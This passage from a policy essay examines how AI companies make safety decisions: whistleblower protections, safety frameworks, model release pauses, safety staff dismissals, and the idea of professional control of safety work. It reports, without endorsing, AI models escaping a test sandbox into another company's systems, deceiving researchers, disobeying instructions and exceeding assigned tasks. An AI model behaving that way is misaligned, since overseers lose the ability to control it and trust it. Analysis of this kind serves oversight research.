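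LawAI lists other weaknesses. Contractors have no protection, although AI companies often use them to test models. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, compared with $1 million for other breaches of SB 53, so the main deterrent is the employee's own lawsuit. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger if the company has broken no law. Gujarat's factories cut their pollution because a regulator acted on honest reports, but an AI employee may risk their job to inform an office that can do little.

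New York, by contrast, removed protection for employees and contractors from the final version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. AI workers in New York may still be better protected than those in California because of an ordinary employment law. New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* covers former employees and most individual contractors. It protects reports of any practice that the worker reasonably believes poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", with no minimum number of deaths. Before going to a public body, the worker must usually give the employer a chance to correct the problem, unless the danger is imminent or the employer would hide the evidence.

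New York's law also protects a worker who refuses to take part in the dangerous practice, as Ines does by refusing to sign. California's general law protects a refusal only when taking part would break the law.

The European Union's Whistleblowing Directive protects a still wider group, including contractors, suppliers, job applicants and relatives who might suffer because of the report. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the directive covers breaches of the EU's AI Act from 2 August 2026. Staff can send anonymous reports through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The directive covers breaches of EU law, so it does not protect someone who reports a danger that the law does not address. Koivula and Koch think it unclear whether it covers risks from models that a company uses only internally. The directive also applies only to working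 relationships under EU law, which leaves out most people who build advanced models in California.

A federal law to protect AI whistleblowers is still only a proposal. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. By mid-October the House had passed its version of that bill, but the Senate's had got no further than committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

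Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, praise the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* from Chuck Grassley's office because it protects warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger that breaks no law. They give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of a test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An employee who had foreseen this and warned the government might have had no protection under existing law. However, the bill's definition refers to a failure "to appropriately respond" to such a danger. A strict reading would require an employee to show both that the danger exists and that the company has mishandled it, which is difficult in the weeks before a launch. The campaign groups AIWI and CARMA (2026) want Congress to delete the phrase.

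### What an employer may still punish

Employers take the least legal risk when they punish an expert for breaching confidentiality. SB 53 overrides confidentiality agreements only where they would block a report to the people the act lists, who do not include journalists or the public. A 2016 federal law lets employees give trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected breach of law. An American tester who sends alarming results to a newspaper can therefore be fired and sued, even if the results are correct. EU law, by contrast, protects people who go public after the authorities have failed to act, usually within three months, or when the public interest is in imminent danger. It also lets them disclose trade secrets where that is necessary to expose a breach of law.

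Employers can also discourage criticism through agreements that staff sign when they leave. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to promise never to criticise the company. Sayidali and colleagues note that OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and that the law gave him little protection.

Ordinary management decisions remain lawful too, unless someone can connect them to a protected report. A company may reorganise a team, give the next model to a different tester or dismiss someone for poor work. When it dismisses someone who has recently objected, as OpenAI did in a disputed case in 2026, outsiders can seldom tell the real reason. An employee can also follow the official procedure and still lack protection. SB 53 lets anyone who reports in good faith use the anonymous channel, but protects them from retaliation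 only if they also had reasonable cause for their belief.

Of these restrictions, the one on talking to colleagues elsewhere may damage a profession most, because Freidson's model relies on those colleagues' judgment. If Ines showed her results to a respected tester at another company and asked whether a one-hour limit was sound practice, she would be seeking a second opinion, as doctors do, but her employer could normally dismiss her for it.

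## Who makes safety judgments in AI companies, and who can overrule them?

A tester who shows alarming results to a peer at another company can be fired, so staff have to argue most disputes about a model's safety inside the company that built it. The outcome depends on who makes the decision and whether anyone above that person hears the objection. The biggest developers describe much of this in their safety frameworks.

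### From a test result to a release

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A model with "High" capability could make existing kinds of severe harm easier, and OpenAI promises not to release one until safeguards have made the risk small enough. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new kinds of severe harm, so the safeguards must also work during development. Technical staff test the model, and then the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews whether the safeguards are sufficient. According to OpenAI's announcement of the second version, the group may recommend a release, further tests or stronger protections. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

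The framework lets the board reverse decisions as well as oversee them. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general also obtained a commitment that the committee could halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds allowed it. The committee can therefore stop a launch that the chief executive wants, though it relies on management for much of its information.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, the company's own specialists assess the risks of its models and draft a Risk Report. Colleagues criticise the draft, and outside experts usually do too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then receive the report and the criticism and make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what the company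 may do next. Afterwards they share their decision, the report and the internal criticism with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The Trust is a body outside management that checks how Anthropic develops and deploys AI. Its members, who since July have included the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, hold no shares in the company (Anthropic, 2026). The Trust is best known for its power to elect directors, but it also has a say over models in one situation. Anthropic may argue that a dangerous model adds little to the total danger because other companies' models are dangerous too. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. This requirement is well chosen because every company in a race can use the argument, and it gets easier to make as the race gets worse.

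In other cases the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve the relevant decisions to develop or release a model. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. The European court that ruled on data protection officers would have asked whether someone who helps direct the building of models can also check that work. Anthropic's policy does not forbid one person from holding both roles, and it has no rule for resolving a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive.

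Google DeepMind gives the decision to committees. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches one of the listed danger levels needs a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company may make the model generally available only after a governance body finds the safety case adequate. The framework's three examples of such bodies, including the company's AGI Safety Council, are all internal. A September 2025 revision extended safety cases to some large-scale internal uses of models. A council spreads responsibility more widely than Anthropic's pair of officers does, which makes it harder to pressure or blame any one person.

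In all three companies the specialists advise and somebody more senior decides. British life insurance ended up with a similar arrangement after Equitable Life, except that a regulator could hold the insurers' directors to account.

Suppose that Ines, the invented tester who would not sign, worked at Anthropic. Her objection to dropping eight doubtful tasks would go into the internal criticism, which the board and the Trust would receive only after the chief executive and the officer had approved the report. She could also complain, anonymously if she preferred, that the company had broken its own policy. Anthropic promises to investigate such complaints, protect the people who make them, and let staff choose a recipient other than the officer. But this channel is for breaches of the policy, and the policy allows the two executives to disagree with her. OpenAI's framework also directs staff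 to a procedure for raising concerns about violations and about how the company carries it out. Neither company gives her a panel like the NRC's, which must consider whether a staff member's technical judgment was right.

### Limits that someone has to interpret

The limit in Ines's company was 20 tasks out of 100, but real frameworks rarely set such exact limits. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a danger threshold. It recommends instead that developers make "a strong argument" that the risk is under control, and it acknowledges that companies may have very different ideas of a good argument.

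Anthropic had already faced this problem in February 2026, when it decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. In its policy change log, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. Such assessments call for discretion in Freidson's sense. His model would leave them to the specialists' peers, whereas Anthropic leaves them to two executives who have heard from the specialists. The lack of exact limits also weakens the route that California's SB 53 gives staff for reporting a breach of a published framework.

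Later that month, in version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Since April the policy has stated explicitly that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, so executives now decide whether to pause in cases where the policy used to require it.

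The same executives propose changes to the policy, but the board must approve them after consulting the Trust. Five versions took effect between February and July 2026. Not all of the changes loosened the policy. Version 3.2, from April, gave the Trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

### Findings that stopped a model

OpenAI stopped or delayed its work over safety several times in 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes a model that the company trained for very long tasks and gave to a limited number of staff. The model failed in ways that the company's tests had missed, so OpenAI suspended access and used the failures to design new tests.

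A bigger pause followed in August, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra, a separate, unreleased model, might have Critical capability in cyberattacks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that the company had halted reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the models it meant to release next, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. According to Fortune (2026), the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at this threshold, and the company had never before paused AI development over safety. The written limit seems to have worked as the limit of 20 does in Ines's company, though OpenAI also cited the Hugging Face break-in and the rapid progress of its research as reasons for the pause.

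The August document also describes a rule that gives some staff power over work in progress. Software monitors training runs and tests in which models use tools. If it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The heating at Watts Bar continued because people hesitated, whereas under this rule hesitation should lead to a pause. The rule covers emergencies during training or testing, but not the decision to launch a finished model.

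OpenAI released Astra in early September as GPT-6 Astra. Its safety overview reported that Astra set off about half as many serious warnings of misaligned behaviour as Sol, another OpenAI model, in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks. The company also extended its monitoring to customers' use of the model with tools. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, had called the August pause a positive sign. She argued that it matters whether companies give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not how long any delay lasts. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which quotes her, found no assurance that companies would give themselves that time.

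On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had failed to meet the company's safety standards (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). The launch had been due in October, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) summarises press reports that the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and taken actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, explained the decision to the *Wall Street Journal*. Whoever made the decision, the company gave up a nearly finished product because of what its own testers found.

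On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It was also delaying the training of its latest model (ABC News (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Nine months earlier, the company had dropped its promise to pause, so this was largely its leaders' choice.

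The company's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), so investors may sometimes reward caution. Amodei has also long argued that competition can push companies to be safer. But one day's trading cannot show how shareholders would react to a year's delay. In September, after both companies had paused some training, Fortune (2026) remarked that each seemed to want to look more careful than its rival without slowing so much that it lost customers to it.

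These cases are good evidence that executives sometimes act on safety findings even when doing so hurts the company. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens, because companies announce the pauses they choose to make, and outsiders have no comparable list of warnings that leaders heard and rejected.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", but did not describe the violations. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

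ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the researchers' account from their online posts and a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak considered talking to METR part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring and, according to the letter, had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also warned that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly, and urged the company to keep its promise to let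 in outside safety monitors.

Nobody can settle the dispute without knowing what the three disclosed. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can have a genuine rule on confidentiality and enforce it more eagerly against people whose work is inconvenient. Either way, OpenAI wrote the rule, investigated the breach and chose the penalty. A hospital can likewise fire a doctor accused of improperly sharing a patient's records, but a board that the hospital does not control decides whether the doctor acted unprofessionally. Korbak had no such board to clear him or confirm that he had been careless.

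The case also affects people who kept their jobs. Outside evaluators learn a good deal from conversations with staff, who will say less if they don't know which conversations are safe. Since 2020, American aircraft makers have not been allowed to stop their certifiers from talking to the FAA. METR is a private organisation, not a regulator, so staff who talk to it have no equivalent protection. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by publishing what staff may tell an evaluator without asking permission.

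### Two resignations

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and explained why in *The Atlantic* in early October. He wrote that his former colleagues were intelligent and well-meaning, but that the company "has thrived by trial and error" and was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care. He did not accuse anyone of suppressing a finding. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where slow planning and several layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research systems, working more with outside testers, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Constantin (2026) reports both sides in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*.

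Robinson's complaint resembles Vaughan's account of NASA more than the usual story of a silenced expert. If he is right, guaranteeing testers' freedom to speak would not be enough, because the schedule leaves them too little time to find out what they should report. OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra only days earlier, which suggests that its tests can still stop a launch but does not show that they catch every problem.

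Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research and stayed at the company, then personally put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, but judged current models to be low-risk.

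In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends Anthropic's general decision to keep building AI, arguing that a halt is infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he believes careful developers can make the risks very small. He now also wants the industry to slow down. Amodei's case answers Coxon on whether to build AI at all, but not on who should decide whether Anthropic has been careful enough.

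A medicines factory cannot release a batch if its only Qualified Person resigns, but an AI company can launch as planned after a safety researcher leaves, with one fewer person to question the decision. By August 2026 OpenAI had also lost its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams there. OpenAI's leaders rely on advice from people with such experience when they decide on a release.

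### Outsiders inside the company

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company under an agreement on access and publication. In "An update on independent evaluators" (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

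In November, OpenAI made agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own conclusions, according to the company's "Our first phase of embedded assessments". OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask an assessor to delay publication.

These agreements let assessors inspect and report, but a report alone cannot stop a model's release. The comparison with bank examiners also overstates the assessors' independence. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners because they work for the government, whereas Amodei describes Anthropic's decision to admit evaluators as voluntary and unilateral. Presumably either company could end its arrangement or let it lapse, with some damage to its reputation. Even an assessor who takes no fee needs the company's permission to enter. Amodei wants legislation on embedded evaluators,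 which could remove that dependence if it let someone other than the company appoint them.

Anthropic's policy provides separately for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports, with stricter rules on independence. A reviewing organisation may have no financial stake in Anthropic, and its income and success should not depend entirely on AI companies. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers see nearly everything, apart from passages Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and may publish their criticisms if they keep the company's secrets. These conditions partly resemble the reforms that worked in Gujarat, where plants no longer chose their own auditors. But the policy requires a review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that could automate AI research, or when the Trust asks for one. Reviewers also receive the report after the executives have approved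 it.

The White House has asked for something less demanding from more companies. Six of them, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, signed its Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The text had no dates, but in December the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| What each company has agreed to do | By the end of |
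|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | January 2027 |
| Try to have a committee of independent directors meet to check compliance | January 2027 |

The commitments are voluntary, so a company can abandon them without breaking any law. They set no date by which the auditors must finish. Each company hires its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories used to. The board committee could address this by choosing the auditor itself and receiving the report before management can edit it, as audit committees have done for company accounts since Enron. The Accord's deadlines do not require the committee to do either. The commitments are still an advance for companies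 that had no such team or auditor, because somebody will at least be responsible for checking.

### Should safety staff answer to someone else?

Barkett and colleagues argue that none of this will be enough while safety staff answer to managers who are under pressure to launch. They want safety teams to report through a structure insulated from launch schedules, with the power to delay or halt a release. Those managers should not be able to override the safety teams. They also want some findings shared outside the company.

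Barkett and colleagues point out that AI companies write their own safety policies, run the tests and enforce the results, much as Boeing did on the FAA's behalf. They think these companies are already drifting towards failure through what Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance, and that the division of work between teams keeps warnings from the people who could act on them. More rules and tests will not help much if the people who apply them share the same deadline. Barkett and colleagues therefore want companies to treat earlier successful releases as "precedent rather than proof", and to have a team that is not responsible for meeting the deadline.

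There is less evidence for this remedy than for the diagnosis. Barkett and colleagues studied Challenger, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and the 737 MAX because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They acknowledge that such cases show how the drift works, not how often it ends in failure. A fair test would also need organisations whose safety staff had a separate reporting line, and organisations without one that avoided disaster. FAA managers overruled their specialists on Boeing designs, so a separate reporting line can still lead to someone just as anxious about the schedule.

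There is also a serious case for leaving the decision with executives. Testers have no special authority over whether a risk is worth taking, and somebody has to weigh the danger against a model's benefits, including its use in defending computer systems, and against what competitors will do if the company waits. A safety team with a veto would take the blame for a disaster but lose little from a needless delay, so it might refuse too often. It is also easier to hold executives responsible if they cannot point to a safety department that approved the decision. Britain's insurance regulator made the same choice after the near-collapse of the insurer Equitable Life.

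Safety staff could also know less if they are separated from researchers. A team on another floor with its own director may be the last to hear about a strange result. Under its 30-minute rule, OpenAI pages researchers along with the safety and security teams, because the people running an experiment are often best placed to recognise a false alarm.

The weak point in the executives' case is whom they answer to. A chief executive answers to directors and shareholders, who gain from a release, while many of the people a failure would hurt have no vote. Holding the executive responsible after a catastrophe would do little for those people. The accountability argument would be stronger if outsiders could see what the specialists had recommended. Anthropic partly allows this by sharing unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and publishing a redacted version, which makes it harder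 to misrepresent the specialists unnoticed.

Much of what Barkett and colleagues want would still let executives make the final decision. The specialists could have the final say on what their tests found, and a director who isn't responsible for the launch schedule could set their pay and promotion. The executives could then decide in writing whether to accept the risk. At Anthropic, the board and the Trust now normally receive the internal criticism after the decision. If they received it a week beforehand, the chief executive could still approve the release, but the directors would have time to stop it.

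## Do AI safety staff meet the conditions for professional control, and could they?

If directors received the specialists' criticism a week before a launch, they would still have to decide how far to trust it. A hospital board can trust doctors' advice partly because doctors have passed demanding exams and can lose their licences. AI safety staff have no equivalent exams or licences. Freidson's model of professionalism has five parts: theoretical knowledge, reserved tasks, a sheltered labour market, control over training, and a commitment to good work. In late 2026, AI safety staff have much of the commitment to good work but only a little of the other four.

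### Could colleagues call a judgment wrong?

Professional control requires colleagues to agree on enough to recognise incompetent work. They don't need a complete rulebook, which would leave no room for discretion. People in AI safety agree on rather little. Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing the most advanced AI systems.

Part of the difficulty is that safety research has to show what a system will not do, even when someone tries to make it, whereas most AI research has to show what a system can do (Navaie 2026, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*). A model that behaves well in 99.9 per cent of tests may fail disastrously in the rest, or may behave well only because it has detected the test. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie thinks nobody can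 calculate a comparable figure for AI, because researchers have no long record of failures and the systems keep changing.

Researchers also seem to rarely check one another's results. In Navaie's pilot study of ten papers, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its main claim, although nine discussed their limitations seriously. Navaie coded the papers alone, and the sample is so small that the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28 per cent. A second exercise, on eight influential papers, is harder to interpret because Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group, but the published scores give three of the four groups roughly half marks.

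Even so, colleagues could already call some judgments wrong. Ines, the invented tester, works for a company that wants to drop eight tasks from a test after seeing the score. Navaie wants researchers to register their analysis plans in advance so that they can't choose the analysis that gives the answer they want. A panel could apply that standard without knowing whether the model had memorised the eight tasks. It would have more trouble judging the one-hour time limit, since testers have no agreed way to estimate what an attacker could do in a month. It would have very little basis for deciding whether the model was safe.

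Mathematicians are trying to supply firmer theory. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists open problems for newcomers and mentions an online atlas of relevant computer-checked proofs. A checked proof is as clear a standard as any profession has, but it applies to a real model only if the model meets its assumptions. Testers would still need judgment to decide whether it does.

Settling standards too early is risky. Brundage and colleagues warn that conventional standards take years to update, while AI capabilities change within months, so auditors could end up checking for things that no longer matter. They propose fixing the general goals of an audit and letting the methods change. That is sensible for auditors, but it would make it difficult to discipline testers, because a tester accused of bad practice could reply that good practice had recently changed.

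### Anyone may sign

In the United States, an AI company may ask anyone to judge whether a model is safe. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) argued that AI developers had no equivalent of a doctor's licence to lose, and that they did not formally provide a public service, so they were not obliged to put the public's interests first. Both points still apply to safety staff.

The European Union has gone a little further. Companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to independent outside evaluations if they can find qualified assessors. Signing is voluntary, and Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026. The duty is also weakest while the occupation is small, because companies are exempt when they can't find qualified assessors.

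Earlier writers wanted to license AI developers in general. *Could regulating the creators deliver trustworthy AI?* (2020) set out the argument that the state should control some of the work of computer scientists, as it does for accountants and lawyers. *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (2021) proposed a single AI profession modelled on medicine, with national registers, so that developers could refuse unethical work without suffering for it. Its reasoning is close to Freidson's, since a refusal hinders the employer only if the replacement is bound by the same code. But the proposal has to define an AI developer, which could mean anyone from a chip designer to a hospital employee who adjusts a scheduling program. Most of these people never make judgments about catastrophic risk.

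Reserving one task, such as signing a safety audit, would be easier. Brundage and colleagues recommend accrediting auditors at several levels and in several specialities. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could take accreditation away, similar to the board that oversees American financial auditors. The government would give final approval to the non-profit's standards.

Freidson thought an occupation also needed an organised body to negotiate with the state. Eight organisations, including METR and RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. It may become such a body, and has recommended baseline terms for evaluations. But its founding members are organisations, so it does not represent testers employed by AI companies.

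The main danger of licensing is that the government would grant a monopoly before anyone knew which methods worked. The first licence holders would probably write the examination for everyone else, and might exclude outsiders with better ideas. Reserving only the signature for them would limit the damage, because unlicensed researchers could still test models and publish what they found.

### Scarce skills and the power to leave

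AI safety staff have no shelter in the labour market, but their skills are scarce. Scarcity helps the researchers themselves more than it protects their safety judgments, because a company may pay a great deal to hire a good tester and still let a more agreeable one make the decision.

Much of the pay comes as shares, which employees typically own only after a period of service. Someone who resigns in protest before then loses them. Even after that period, the shares could lose value if a safety finding delays a launch. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, warn that staff may withhold information from outside reviewers to protect their pay, or because they fear breaching a confidentiality agreement. They cite a study in which people acted dishonestly as a group when they shared a reward, and suggest that a successful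 launch or a rising company valuation could be such a reward.

Shares can also make people more independent. A researcher who has sold their shares may never need another salary, which is a more secure living than Freidson had in mind. But this freedom to criticise the company depends on the company's success, and employees gain it mainly after they leave.

AI safety staff have few alternatives to working at an AI company. By May 2025 only 12 companies had published a safety framework. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised outside evaluators employed perhaps a few hundred people to work full-time on the most advanced AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, Apollo Research 15 to 20, and Britain's AI Security Institute more than 100 technical staff.

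On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, asked safety-minded staff to use the one power they clearly have, which is to leave. In *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*, Bengio (2026) argued that the companies' safety work was not slowing a dangerous race enough, because it sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to release. He conceded that insiders had far more information and resources than outsiders, and said he was not judging those who stayed.

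Resigning puts pressure on an employer that cannot operate without the people who resign. The emergency clinicians in Eugene, Oregon, had this power because an emergency department cannot open without doctors. An AI company, however, can release a model without a safety team. If its most cautious testers resign, the launch may become easier because fewer people who might object remain. Researchers who build the models have more power because development slows without them.

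Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in September alarmed the public, was one of those researchers. He had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. According to *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026), he left two months before any of his shares vested, and his announcement drew more than 115 million views, though many were probably repeat views by the same people. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged, partly because AI companies' chief executives called for a slowdown in the same days. Others had resigned with similar warnings before. This time, important staff who were still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our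 lives'* (Nolan, 2026).

So one resignation had a large effect, but through publicity rather than by depriving Anthropic of labour it could not replace. The public may take less notice of the tenth resignation than of the first. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned, describes why many people stay in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). He says that safety researchers he knows feel trapped, because they worry that less conscientious people will take their places if they stop, and that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. A protected labour market would ease the first worry.

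Benton left to join METR, and Bengio wants people to join organisations such as LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. He is recruiting as well as warning, which is a reason to read his letter with some care. He also reports that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work. That money may help safety staff more than the appeal to resign, because researchers who have somewhere else to work can refuse an instruction without leaving the field.

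### Learning the work

People enter AI safety by many routes, and no degree is compulsory. Antonin points out that Coxon had no doctorate. *Math for AI safety* recommends two programmes, MATS and SPAR, which pair newcomers with a mentor for a first research project, and lists research institutes that offer longer fellowships or visits. Experienced researchers therefore do much of the teaching, as Freidson's model requires. But a fellowship is closer to an apprenticeship than to medical school. Nobody has to complete one, and it doesn't license people to do work that others can't.

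The paper lists four funders: the UK government's AI Security Institute and three private grantmakers, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Cooperative AI Foundation, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. This money lets people study AI safety without working for an AI company, but it also gives a few donors influence over which questions beginners learn to ask. The donors are not fully independent of the companies either, since Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was an early investor in Anthropic.

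A university degree with a common syllabus would spread control more widely, and full-time teachers could develop the field's theory without selling their services to anyone. But professors usually cannot examine the newest models as closely as company staff can. Navaie wants researchers to disclose any privileged access to models or computing power, because outsiders without it cannot repeat the work. A school without such access would be teaching methods that its own staff could not fully test. Universities would need guaranteed access to recent models, and companies that granted access voluntarily could also withdraw it.

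### A commitment without a common rule

Many AI safety staff care about more than pay. Coxon gave up his shares, and Benton describes former colleagues who are "terrified" by the systems they are building. But they lack a shared statement of what this commitment requires.

Navaie's July 2026 paper contains a draft code of eight principles for safety research. Researchers would publish their plans and data, report failures as well as successes, and claim no more than their evidence supports. An independent team would try to refute any major safety claim. Researchers would also preserve their data and models for later checks, invite others to attack their results, keep a register of what they do not know, and state which decisions their findings can support. The duties grow with the stakes, so someone exploring an early idea mainly has to label guesses as guesses, while a claim that a company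 uses to justify releasing a model has to meet all eight principles.

Some safety results are too dangerous to publish, such as a working method for making a weapon. Under the draft code, researchers could remove the dangerous details, share them only with vetted outsiders, or delay publication. A committee including a reviewer independent of the study would decide, and its members would sign a public record of what they had withheld and when they would reconsider. To discourage researchers from complying only on paper, journals and funders would check a random sample of the released material, and outsiders would reproduce some important claims chosen by lottery.

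Navaie admits that a company that adopted the code alone would take on a burden its rivals avoided. He therefore wants conferences, funders and regulators to impose it together, and suggests that funders spend 5 to 10 per cent of their safety research budgets on attempts to refute prominent claims. Conferences and funders can enforce a code on people who want to publish or need a grant. But a company can release a model without publishing a paper or receiving a grant, so only regulators could apply the code to the judgments that matter most.

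The draft's eight principles also leave out the problem that troubles Ines, which is what a researcher should do when an employer overrules a finding. The American engineers' code does answer that question, although the answer did not save the BART engineers' jobs. AI safety staff disagree about it in public. Bengio thinks people who put safety first should leave, Benton chose to check the companies from outside, and many others believe they can do the most good by staying. All three positions may be sincere, but a manager cannot learn from the field what a conscientious tester must refuse to do.

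A 2024 ethnography of the AI safety community by Ahmed and colleagues suggests that informal ties have partly replaced written duties. It looked particularly at the part of the community with roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. According to Navaie's summary, they observed online forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions, and found a close-knit network that relied heavily on trust and reputation. People in such a network have good reason to keep their friends' respect, but those friendships are much less useful to an outsider who has to decide whether to believe a safety judgment.

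### Auditors outside the companies

Employees might not need all this protection if qualified outsiders reviewed their work. Homewood and colleagues examine a modest version of this, in which a reviewer checks only whether a company has followed its own safety framework. The reviewer could report a release that exceeded the company's limit, but could not object if the company had raised the limit first. Vague promises would also be hard to verify.

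Homewood and colleagues compare several kinds of firm that could conduct compliance reviews. They rate evaluators such as METR highly for knowledge of AI but low for compliance reviews, which these evaluators had never conducted. The four largest accounting firms have the opposite strengths. The paper therefore suggests an accounting firm for the simplest kind of review, and adds an evaluation firm or other specialists for more demanding ones. Using an accounting firm would bring in an established profession with licences and disciplinary bodies, but it could also leave AI specialists as subcontractors, with accountants deciding what their findings mean. A company that failed the simplest kind of review would not have to delay anything, while in the stronger versions it would hold back certain steps until it complied in the most important areas.

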